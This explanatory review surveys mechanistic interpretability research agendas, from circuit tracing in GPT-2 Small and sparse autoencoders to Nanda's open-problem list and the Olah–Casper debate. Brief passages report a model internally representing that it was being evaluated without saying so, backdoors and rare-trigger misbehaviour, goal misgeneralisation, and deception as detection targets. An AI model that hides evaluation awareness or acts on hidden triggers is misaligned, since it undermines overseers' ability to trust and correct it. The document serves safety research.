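# Open-problem lists and research agendas in mechanistic interpretability: what they tell researchers to study, and how far they are followed

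## What is an open-problem list in mechanistic interpretability, and which are the main ones?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes for each input. Engineers can print out all of these numbers, but nobody chose them individually, and reading billions of them doesn't show why a language model picked one word over another. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, contrasts this with ordinary software, which behaves as it does because a programmer wrote it that way.

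A large network also contains far more than anyone can examine. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, reports that its researchers found over 30 million distinct concepts in one medium-sized model, and thinks even a small model may hold a billion. So researchers must choose what to study, and since 2020 some have published advice on how to choose. An open-problem list is a published set of unsolved questions for other researchers to work on. In practice, these lists overlap with research agendas, which set out what a team or author will study, or thinks others should study, and why.

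### One sentence, traced through a network

The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this form.

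A person could solve the task by collecting the names (Mary, John, John), striking out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues investigated whether the network does something similar, and which of its parts, or components, are involved. They examined attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 Small has 144 of them, and 26 are mainly responsible for its performance on this task. Some heads act at the second "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps a third group, the name-mover heads, from copying "John". The name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

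The 26 heads and the connections between them form a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Wang and colleagues found it by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a Mary-and-John sentence but replaced one head's output with its output from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" dropped, that head had carried information needed for the task. They then replaced the output of the attention heads outside the circuit with an average value, and the model kept 87% of its original preference for the right name.

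The same paper shows that this explanation is only partial, even though it covers just a one-word completion in a very small model. When the researchers switched off all the name-mover heads, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and found a gap as large as 87% of the original preference. The work concentrated on attention heads and left the MLP layers, which contain the network's neurons, largely unexplained.

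### Features, and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses three properties in the Mary-and-John task: which name is the indirect object, which is the subject, and which of the two comes first. Researchers draw circuits between features as well as between heads. In Amodei's example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin".

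Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features overlap. GPT-2 Small, for example, passes only 768 numbers per text position from layer to layer, so it has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. The overlap makes features harder to list than if each had its own neuron or direction. Many researchers have attributed single neurons' frequent responses to several unrelated things to superposition, but this explanation is disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the best-known evidence for superposition in image models, which Cammarata helped to publish, was misread, and that most neurons in modern models make sense when studied directly.

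Researchers who accept superposition usually separate the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where a is the original activation, â is the SAE's reconstruction of it and f is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. One widely used SAE for GPT-2 Small turns the 768 numbers in each activation into 24,576 features.

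That formula has no term for what a feature means. Makelov and colleagues point out that it is a substitute for the real goal, and that nobody has a list of the true features to check the result against. So they built a reference set of features from known labels, such as which name was the subject. The SAEs found interpretable features for the task, but those features gave less control over the model's answer than the reference set did.

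A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used both tools to predict the model's failures on 300 Mary-and-John sentences. They required the right name as the next word, a stricter test than Wang and colleagues had used, and the model failed 61 times. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe on the raw activations scored 0.929, and a classifier given the 100 most informative SAE features scored 0.927. The SAE therefore added readable labels but no predictive power.

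The labels could also mislead. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active because 45 of the sentences had John handing over "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, accuracy on these sentences did not improve, going from 6.7% to 4.4%.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. In its best-known demonstration of this, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

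### Four kinds of target

A target is what a document tells researchers to study, and there are four kinds. Some are behaviours, where researchers ask, for example, how a model adds two numbers or completes the sentence about Mary and John. Others are components, where they ask what a particular neuron represents. Cammarata, for instance, followed a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

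Other problems are about methods. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, and an obvious next problem is to automate this. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs six automatic circuit-finding algorithms on the Mary-and-John task and checks the heads they pick against the ones already found by hand.

The remaining problems concern uses of interpretability, specifically whether a model's internals can reveal deception or something else that its output leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to turn activations into plain-language descriptions. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented internally that it was being evaluated without mentioning this in its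 output.

The mix of targets on a list matters because each kind calls for a different model and a different criterion for success. Someone working on a behaviour problem will want a well-defined task in a small model, such as GPT-2 Small, and can stop when the circuit reproduces most of the behaviour. Studying whether a model can tell a test from real use and hide that it knows requires a far more capable model. A list made up mostly of component problems tends to produce catalogues of neurons and features that aren't tied to a particular task.

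How strong a finding looks can also depend on the kind of problem it is meant to answer. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design sentences that would confuse GPT-2 Small. Since the model relies on spotting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This is good evidence for the circuit as an account of the model's behaviour, but only a modest use of it because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. A list of uses encourages researchers to make that comparison with simpler approaches, which a list of behaviours may not do.

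Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar gap between methods and uses in its own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team could not say what better scores showed about the usefulness of SAEs. It learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

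### The main documents

The earliest document here is the essay "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, which set out a programme for studying networks through features and circuits. Neel Nanda's sequence of posts "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" followed in December 2022. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, has the broadest authorship, with 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits.

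Several more recent documents, including the DeepMind post, each present the plans of a single organisation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) covers the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) covers Anthropic's team. Amodei's essay is closer to a public appeal, but he too urges researchers towards particular work.

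| Date | Authors | Intended reader | Form | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Olah, Cammarata and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | Essay in the online journal *Distill* | To make the case for studying networks through features and circuits |
| From December 2022 | Neel Nanda | People new to the field | Sequence of blog posts, with problems graded by difficulty | To show newcomers where they could start and make progress |
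| January 2025; journal version September 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues | Researchers and funders | Review article | To survey the state of the field and the problems it may benefit from putting first |
| April 2025 | Amodei | AI companies, scientists and governments | Personal essay | To argue that interpretability must mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful |
| December 2025 | Nanda and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Interpretability researchers who share the team's goals | Team agenda, with a companion post on research areas | To explain the team's change of direction and invite others to join it |
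| June 2026 | Winer (ARC) | Readers of ARC's earlier accounts of its research | Personal account of an organisation's agenda | To give an updated picture of what ARC is trying to do |
| December 2026 | Lindsey (Anthropic) | Researchers outside the team | Team update | To describe the team's current work and the reasons for it |

These documents have different purposes, which limits what we can learn by comparing them. Nanda's 2022 list was meant to give beginners problems they could make progress on. It therefore favours concrete problems, and Nanda warned at the time that it left out many important but less concrete ones. It also leaves out sparse autoencoders, but the work that made them popular for language models came out only in 2023.

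The 2025 review is closer to a list of what the field as a whole still needs. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. According to a notice in the review, its views are not necessarily those of any one author, so all 29 authors would not necessarily work on every problem it lists.

A team's plan sets out what that team should do, given its people and tools. DeepMind's team says that it picks problems where it has an advantage over other safety researchers, and that it does not consider the more ambitious work it moved away from useless. Winer's account is narrower still, since Winer writes as one member of ARC and does not claim to speak for the organisation. A topic may be missing from documents like these because the writers thought it unpromising, too hard for a newcomer, or better suited to another team, so only an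 explicit argument against the topic shows that they rejected it.

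## What did the 2022 list of 200 concrete problems ask people to study?

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* covers nine research areas, each in its own post with Nanda's reasons for studying the area, practical advice and the problems themselves. The list was for newcomers, so he chose problems on which he thought they could most easily make progress.

For circuits, Nanda advises starting with an easy problem, ideally one with a single correct next token (a word or piece of a word), one natural wrong answer to compare it with, and a pattern common enough in ordinary text that the model has probably learned it well. A programmer should also be able to write a short algorithm for the task. The Mary-and-John task has all of these properties. Nanda accepts that such problems are cherry-picked and that the field ultimately wants results on ones that aren't, but he recommends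 learning the skills first.

Hardware also limited which models people could study. At the time, a free online notebook could run a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, but one with 20 billion probably needed several graphics processors. Nanda was keen to see work on larger models, which can do arithmetic and learn from examples in the prompt, but he advised against starting with them.

### Grades, stars and the number of problems

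Nanda graded each problem from A to D and called the grades and time estimates rough guesses. Many problems got a range, such as B–C, because they have an easy version and a hard one.

| Grade | Meaning | Rough time | Example | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good for a beginner | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation | Check whether the Mary-and-John circuit also appears in replicas of GPT-2 Small trained from five different random starting points | 64 |
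| B | Approachable for a beginner, but a substantial project | At least several weeks | Explain how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms | 169 |
| C | Harder or less well defined | Often two to three months | Find the specific heads or neurons that a model uses to recall a fact | 91 |
| D | Ambitious, and only a rough idea so far | None given | Test whether the smooth improvement of models during training is the average of many small, sudden jumps | 15 |

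The last column comes from a table that volunteers made. Jay Bailey put the problems into the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could browse them, sign up for one and link to finished work. A contributor called Kunvar then made a filterable version with 339 entries. It shows one letter where Nanda gave a range, so the counts by grade are approximate.

Most of the extra entries that brought the list from 200 to 339 were already in Nanda's posts. Nanda's own numbering totals 150 problems across five of the nine posts (toy language models, circuits, algorithmic tasks, training dynamics and reinforcement learning), and the spreadsheet has 154 entries for the same five. The volunteers also divided a few problems into several entries.

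Nanda also starred the problems that excited him, a choice he described as entirely subjective. The stars don't narrow the options much. In *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, he starred 17 of the 21 numbered problems. Several of the easiest exercises elsewhere have no star, including training a small network to find the larger of two numbers and working out how it does so. A newcomer who followed the grades would therefore start with different problems from one who followed the stars.

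### The nine categories

| Category | Entries | Share of list | Rated A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features in language models | 63 | 19% | 25 |
| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | 17% | 10 |
| Superposition | 45 | 13% | 6 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 11% | 5 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 11% | 6 |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 10% | 9 |
| Toy language models | 23 | 7% | 3 |
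| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 6% | 0 |
| Image models | 18 | 5% | 0 |

These numbers partly depend on how finely each topic was divided. For example, ten of the techniques entries are about building and using one kind of tool for comparing two models (work now called model diffing). The table is a better guide to what a newcomer would have found in the spreadsheet than to how much Nanda valued each area.

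**Learned features.** Nanda included this category because researchers understood very little of what happens in the MLP layers, which contain a language model's neurons and about two thirds of its parameters. He had built a website, Neuroscope, that shows the passages of text on which each neuron is most active. One A-rated problem is to search it for neurons that represent complex concepts, like one already known to respond to numbers describing groups of people. The participant guesses what a neuron responds to, then writes new text to test the guess. Nanda also asked people to find neurons whose obvious explanation turns out to be wrong, since a few striking passages can easily mislead.

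**Superposition.** Nanda wanted researchers to alternate between studying toy networks and real ones. For "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), Anthropic had trained tiny networks to represent many features in a few dimensions, and found that the most important features got dimensions to themselves. A language model needs information about each token's position in the text, and in GPT-2 Small this information mostly occupies between 6 and 20 of the 768 dimensions. One problem is to find out whether other parts of the model also write to those dimensions. If they don't, positional information has dimensions to itself, as the results from the tiny networks predict for an important feature.

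**Toy language models** have only one to four layers but learn from ordinary text. Nanda released twelve of them for researchers to study. He suggested studying them because they leave less room for complexity between input and output, and because some of what researchers find may recur in larger models. The best precedent for such recurrence was the induction head, an attention head that helps to continue repeated text. For example, if "Neel Nanda" has appeared before and the current word is "Neel", the head raises the score of "Nanda" as the next word. Researchers first found these heads in two-layer models, and later found evidence of them in models of up to 13 billion parameters. One problem on the list is to explain a single neuron completely in a one-layer model, where its output goes straight into the model's prediction. At the time, nobody had published a full explanation of any neuron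 in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

In the **algorithmic tasks** category, researchers train a small network on a task with known rules, then work out what method it has learned. Nanda had done this for addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. His network had learned to represent each number a as angles 2πka/113, for several whole numbers k, and to combine the angles with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This works because angles wrap around after a full turn, just as remainders wrap around after 113. One problem on the list is to find out whether a network trained on ordinary five-digit addition, which involves carrying, uses anything similar. Nanda was less excited about this category than about some others, but thought it good for practice and for checking tools against a known answer.

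**Training dynamics.** Nanda asked why the five-digit addition network learns each digit of the answer in a separate sudden jump. Explaining such jumps might help researchers predict when a new ability will appear in a larger model, or whether a fault such as deception would develop suddenly or gradually. His own priority was understanding the finished model, though, and he doubted that this requires understanding training.

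**Circuits in real language models.** Nanda counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20. Eleven of the problems build on Wang and colleagues' work on the Mary-and-John task. Others involve explaining a new behaviour, such as closing brackets in code or choosing the right pronoun.

**Techniques, tooling and automation.** *200 COP in MI: Techniques, Tooling and Automation* gives two reasons for this category. A network contains an enormous number of possible circuits, and researchers still have to verify any plausible one they find. The field is also too young to have an established toolkit. Many of the problems are about where existing methods fail. One is to find cases where switching off a component gives a misleading result, starting with the name-mover heads. When these are switched off, other heads take over their function.

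**Image models.** Early work in the field was mostly on networks that classify images, and Nanda wanted to know how much of it carries over to language and other types of network. The early layers of image models often contain families of neurons that detect the same thing in different orientations, such as a curve at 0, 45 or 90 degrees. One problem is to look for such families in later layers, where neurons respond to more complex things.

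One topic on the list was reinforcement learning, which trains a model to take actions that earn a reward. Nanda knew of few attempts to reverse engineer such models, and wondered whether they form plans or rely on a large collection of learned rules of thumb. One problem is to predict, from the network's internals, a mistake made by an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still played competently but went to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

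### One problem worked through

For problem 2.4, on acronyms, Nanda gives one prompt, "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (", which should continue with "RFU". He says GPT-2 Small is pretty good at this. He doesn't specify a method, but his general advice on circuits is detailed enough to show how a project would go.

The first step is to vary the prompt without looking inside the model. A participant might remove the earlier example, "(ACG)", to see whether the model needs a pattern to imitate, or try names with two or four words. Made-up organisations help because the model can't have memorised their acronyms. Nanda recommends looking hard for inputs that make the model fail, since beginners often invent elaborate explanations for simple behaviour.

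The participant next chooses what to measure. A model may write an acronym as several tokens, and once it has written the first, the rest may be easier and involve other circuits. So the participant could pick acronyms that GPT-2 Small writes one letter at a time, and start by measuring how it predicts the first letter. They would then prepare a second prompt with the same number of tokens, replacing "Ringmaster" with a word that begins with J. The correct first letter is R for the original prompt and J for the second.

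For each prompt, the participant records

D = z(R) − z(J),

where z is the logit, the raw score that the model assigns to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. To get the logarithm of a token's probability, the model subtracts the same amount from every logit, so D also equals log p(R) − log p(J). D should be high for the first prompt and low for the second. Taking the difference removes whatever raises both letters equally, such as a general tendency to write a capital after an opening bracket.

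Nanda suggests two tools for finding the components responsible. The first, direct logit attribution, estimates how much each attention head and MLP layer contributed directly to D. This is possible because each one adds its output to a running total from which the model computes its final scores. The method works best for the last few layers, because earlier components act mainly by influencing later ones.

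The second tool, activation patching, works anywhere in the network, and it is the replacement method that Wang and colleagues used. The participant runs the model on the J prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the R prompt. A convenient score for the effect is

(D_patched − D_J) / (D_R − D_J),

where D_J and D_R are the values for the two unaltered prompts. A score of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that this component alone was enough to switch the model's preference fully to R. The participant can repeat this for all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and at each position in the text.

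Attention heads move information between positions and MLP layers process it in place, so a natural first guess is that an early part of the network detects that "Ringmaster" begins with R, and a later head copies that information to the position after the bracket. The participant would then want to know whether the same head also supplies the F and the U, by attending to the next word each time, or each letter has its own head.

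The participant needs to explain what each important head does, not just list the heads. The explanation should correctly predict what the model does on new prompts, including those it gets wrong. Nanda advises testing the explanation on many more prompts, with stricter versions of patching, and if possible by reading the weights. The evidence he describes ranges from looking at which words a head attends to, which is quick but unreliable, to replacing the network's weights with ones written by hand. He doesn't say how strong the evidence must be, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether someone had solved problem 2.4.

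### How much of the list was about safety?

Nanda introduces the sequence with an argument about safety, though a circuit for acronyms has no obvious bearing on whether an AI system is dangerous. He argues that a model might do a task well because it is trying to help or because it is deceiving its users, and that with a sufficiently capable model the two would look the same from outside. Elsewhere he has described the situation he has in mind, in which a company must decide whether to release a system it has built that has human-level abilities and has behaved well in every test.

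Only 7 of the 339 entries in the spreadsheet, or about 2%, deal directly with safety. This counts an entry if its text or subheading mentions either a failure that safety researchers worry about, such as deception or the pursuit of a wrong goal, or a model trained with human feedback. Training with human feedback uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model behave as its developers want.

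Three of them (8.5 to 8.7) are about goal misgeneralisation, where a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did. The other four (8.11 to 8.14) are about models trained with human feedback. They include looking for circuits that do longer-term planning and studying the reward model, the separate network that scores answers during this training. No entry mentions deception.

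The rule is debatable, but the share stays small under any reasonable version. Without the human-feedback entries, the count falls to 3, just under 1%. A looser rule could raise the original count from 7 to 11, or about 3%, by adding one entry on how models memorise phone numbers, two on inputs designed to confuse a model, and one on whether agents learn to plan.

Nanda's selection rule explains much of the gap between this share and his introduction, because the safety-related problems were hard. The spreadsheet rates one of the seven B, four C and two D. All seven are in the reinforcement learning category, and Nanda warns in his post on that category that it may be a bad place for a newcomer to start and that a B there is probably harder than a B elsewhere. Three of the seven also depended on a model that CarperAI, an open-source research group, had not yet released.

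He seems to have thought these problems were important. He starred six of the seven, and in the same post he explains that training systems to find creative ways of earning a reward is especially likely to make them seek power or deceive people. He also wanted to know whether such models represent goals internally, and whether researchers could identify them.

The rest of the list was meant to help with safety indirectly. Nanda hoped that work on simple circuits would reveal general principles and produce better tools. A well-understood circuit also lets researchers check faster methods, such as probes, against an answer they already know. On this view, working out how GPT-2 Small completes acronyms makes it a little easier to find out later whether a much larger model is lying.

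Whether this indirect route to safety works depends on how well lessons from small models and simple tasks carry over, which Nanda presented as an open question. Induction heads are good evidence that they do, since researchers found them in very small models and then in much larger ones. But he reported that some techniques that work well in toy models seem to do less well in real ones. He guessed that enough would carry over to justify a good deal of work, provided that researchers kept checking. The list has many problems for checking whether a circuit or method recurs in another model, but none for checking whether any of this helps to detect deception.

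### Nanda's note of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, about a year and a half after the first posts, Nanda added a note to the introduction calling the sequence "fairly out of date". He no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, and hoped to write a second version one day. As an example, he said the list doesn't discuss sparse autoencoders at all, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas of research.

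The omission affects some categories much more than others. In the superposition post, Nanda asked whether researchers could find all the directions in a model's activations that correspond to features, and suggested using probes to look for individual ones. Sparse autoencoders made it possible to search for thousands at once, and he added a separate note to the post saying that they had substantially changed which of its problems matter. They also weakened the case for studying neurons one at a time, which many of the learned-features entries involve. These two categories contain 108 entries, almost a third of the list.

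Most of the circuit problems don't depend on how researchers look for features. The acronym problem, for example, makes as much sense with sparse autoencoders as without them.

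## What did other research agendas from 2020 to 2024 put first?

Nanda's list for beginners is only a rough guide to what experienced researchers thought most important. Several of them published their own priorities between 2020 and 2024, but disagreed about what to do first. One group, at OpenAI and later Anthropic, wanted to understand the basic parts of networks before applying that knowledge to safety. Its critics wanted researchers to show early that their tools helped engineers find and fix faults.

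### Neurons and the connections between them

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying networks much as biologists study cells, starting with single neurons and the weights between them. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each of their three claims, which they called speculative, implied a kind of research.

"Zoom In" claimed that features are the basic units of a network and that researchers can understand them. This meant characterising neurons one at a time. For neurons that seemed to detect curves, the team generated images that activated them most strongly, checked which photographs also did so, and rotated those photographs. As one neuron stopped responding, the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. The team also set weights by hand to detect curves, and these behaved much like the originals.

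They claimed that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can read as algorithms. One neuron, for example, detects cars by responding to windows at the top of a region and wheels at the bottom.

The last claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The team had only anecdotal evidence for this, having seen curve detectors in four types of image model. Olah and colleagues explained that the answer affects what researchers should study. If universality holds, researchers can build a catalogue of features that stays useful when new models appear. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that these stop changing every year.

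This programme put individual features and small circuits first. The team suspected that patterns recurring across many circuits might matter more in the long run, but wanted a solid base of well-understood circuits before studying those patterns.

The main obstacle was neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. In one case the network had a clean car neuron, then spread the car feature over neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The team called this superposition. (Cammarata has since disputed the evidence for superposition in image models.)

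The behaviours in *Zoom In* all involve recognising objects, and the paper doesn't discuss safety. It proposes that the field judge results as a natural science does, by whether a claim about a network survives attempts to refute it. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. The paper recommends this approach over benchmarks, which measure whether a method is useful but not whether its results are true.

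### Superposition as the main target

By 2022 superposition had become the main target for Olah's new team at Anthropic, and the reason was now safety. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used tiny networks to show how it can arise. Such a network has to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers h, then recover the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

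Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error for each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

In the simplest case, two features share one dimension, with weights 1 and −1 and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, with strength x₁, then h = x₁. The network correctly recovers ReLU(x₁) = x₁ for the first feature and ReLU(−x₁) = 0 for the second. It makes errors only when both features are active, because then h = x₁ − x₂ and the two partly cancel.

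If each feature is absent with probability S, independently of the other, both are active with probability (1 − S)². For S = 0.99 that is one case in 10,000, so the network stores a second feature with almost no increase in error. The trained networks stored features in opposite pairs, and in more complicated arrangements as features became rarer.

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought the most promising route was to list all of a model's features, because researchers could then make claims about everything the model represents. Listing the neurons would be enough if there were no superposition and each neuron represented one feature, but nobody knows how to separate features that are in superposition.

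Even a full list of features would not settle the matter, because a model that represents the world well will probably have features for deception, just as it has features for other things people do. Researchers would also need to understand the model's circuits well enough to show that certain ones don't use those features.

The team described three ways to solve superposition:

- **Train models without it.** In the toy networks this was easy. Adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁ on the size of the activations removed superposition, at the cost of less accurate results. In a large model the cost could be high, since superposition lets a network act like a much bigger one. The team suggested looking at designs that use only some of their neurons for each input, because these can afford more neurons for the same amount of computing.
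- **Leave the model alone and find its features afterwards.** This does no harm to the model, but researchers don't know how many features to look for. They would also have to analyse a table of perhaps millions of neurons by billions of tokens.
- **Combine the two**, by training a model with less superposition and then separating the features that still overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described how to control whether superposition occurs at all as the most important of its open questions in practice. Its suggestions, such as penalties and different activation functions, mostly involved changing how models are trained. But finding features after training soon became the dominant approach. By May 2023, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* included a note on attacking superposition with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

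### Why safety came last in the sequence

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explained how work on superposition was supposed to lead to safety. Researchers would first separate the features, so that they could read circuits in language models as they had in image models. They could then check any claim about a model by breaking it down into claims about features and weights.

Next they would look for larger structures. A language model has too many features for anyone to read one by one, so Olah hoped that features come in organised families. Anthropic had found some evidence of this in neurons that each responded to a particular token in a particular language, so two variables, the token and the language, describe the whole family. Researchers had found much less of this structure in language models than in image models, which Olah blamed on superposition.

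Researchers would only then try to show that a model will never lie to or manipulate its users. Such a claim has to hold for every input, including ones unlike anything in the tests, whereas machine learning normally measures average performance on a set of examples. A complete set of features might let researchers cover all of a model's behaviour. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

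Olah also argued for starting at the bottom. He thought that people who start with the question they care about can easily find false support for whatever they already believe. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each layer of an image model to find where it recognises dog heads. The probe may work very well on a layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog head. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector.

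### The case for engineering first

Others thought this order would let researchers work for years without finding out whether their methods were useful. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed over 300 works on the internals of neural networks and concluded that the research was largely unproductive. Engineers rarely used its tools to evaluate or repair models. The reviewers thought the most pressing change was to focus on producing tools engineers would find useful.

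They blamed the way researchers tested their methods. Many papers presented a method's best results, often on small networks and simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Many also treated a plausible hypothesis as a conclusion. For example, a picture generated to excite a neuron might look like a dog, but that alone doesn't show that the neuron detects dogs.

Räuker and colleagues recommended choosing circuits and tasks at random, or letting an adversary choose them. This is nearly the opposite of Nanda's advice to beginners, but the two recommendations are compatible because he was teaching a skill and they were asking how far people can trust a method. However, successes on tasks picked for being easy don't show how a method would do on a hard one.

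They also wanted benchmarks. In one design, somebody plants a flaw in a network and others try to find it with an interpretability tool. Because the organisers know the right answer, the score directly measures whether the tool helps. The survey cited ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs that had driven rapid progress in image classification, as an example of what a good benchmark can do.

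Räuker and colleagues treated deception as an important target. They were also interested in knowledge that a model has but does not show. For example, a model may repeat the myth that bats are blind while internally representing it as false. More generally, they wanted tools for finding failures that nobody had thought to look for, since ordinary tests can already measure the known ones.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, took the criticism further in *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, a 12-post series that began in February 2023. He argued that researchers should compare mechanistic methods with every other way of doing the same job, and give them no extra credit for being difficult or interesting. In one of his examples, an experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a neuron's responses better after seeing ordinary photographs that excited it than after seeing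 images generated to excite it.

Casper also objected to the tasks that researchers chose. If a person can write a short program for a task, the task doesn't need a neural network. Explaining how a network does such a task skips the hardest step, which is forming a hypothesis about a computation that nobody could have written down beforehand. In the work he reviewed, human experts came up with the hypotheses, with great effort. He concluded that automating this step was the only mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritise.

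He proposed judging an explanation by whether it lets someone predict how a model will handle new inputs, change the model's behaviour by editing it, or replace the model with a simpler program. He set two challenges, one with a small image classifier and one with a one-layer transformer, in which researchers had to recover the rule that the network had learned for labelling its inputs. He admitted that these were toy problems, but the researchers attempting them would not have chosen the problems themselves.

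Casper's main safety concern was a model that behaves well until a rare trigger makes it act against its users. He thought finding such a fault was technically very similar to finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. He also doubted that mechanistic interpretability was the only or best way to find such faults. One alternative he favoured was latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when something disturbs its internal activations.

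### Did basic understanding have to come first?

Olah's dog-head example is the best reply to the engineers. A layer that detects only the parts of a dog's head sorts ordinary photographs as well as one that detects whole heads, but it may mistake a picture with fur, eyes and a snout in the wrong places for a dog's head. Safety researchers worry about unusual inputs like this, and a benchmark of ordinary photographs would not reveal the mistake.

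Olah also rejected choosing research by working backwards from safety goals. The field had no agreed concepts or methods yet, and he thought researchers would learn more by following their curiosity until they understood the area better. *Zoom In* had made a similar point with the microscope, which scientists neglected for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one. The comparison is weak evidence because it uses an instrument that turned out to be important, and many other neglected instruments presumably did not.

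Casper accepted exploratory work, but he objected to it taking up most of the effort and wanted researchers who did it to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical. The final step in Olah's plan was to prove that a network will never do certain things. Casper doubted this was feasible, because tiny changes to an input can make a network behave in completely unexpected ways.

The two sides differed most over how long researchers can work without a practical test. Google DeepMind later had trouble judging SAEs by technical scores alone, which supports the engineers on this point. It doesn't refute Olah's plan, because that plan depended on solving superposition, and better scores did not establish that SAEs had solved it.

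### What had changed by 2024

On 18 July 2024, the day before Nanda called his own list out of date, Apollo Research published 46 project ideas that its interpretability team had no time to pursue. The team said that Nanda's list had been very useful to newcomers but that many of its ideas no longer reflected the frontier of research. The team did not rank its own ideas overall, and not every member considered every idea a high priority.

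| Category | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 23 |
| Applied interpretability | 9 |
| Theory | 6 |
| Models designed to be easier to interpret | 3 |
| Philosophy and research on the field itself | 3 |
| Finding features by other methods | 1 |
| Engineering | 1 |

Half of the ideas are therefore about a method that the 2022 list didn't mention, and at least six ideas in the other categories also use it. Many involve transcoders, a variant that imitates the computation in an MLP layer, whereas an SAE only reconstructs activations. Researchers can use a transcoder to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next.

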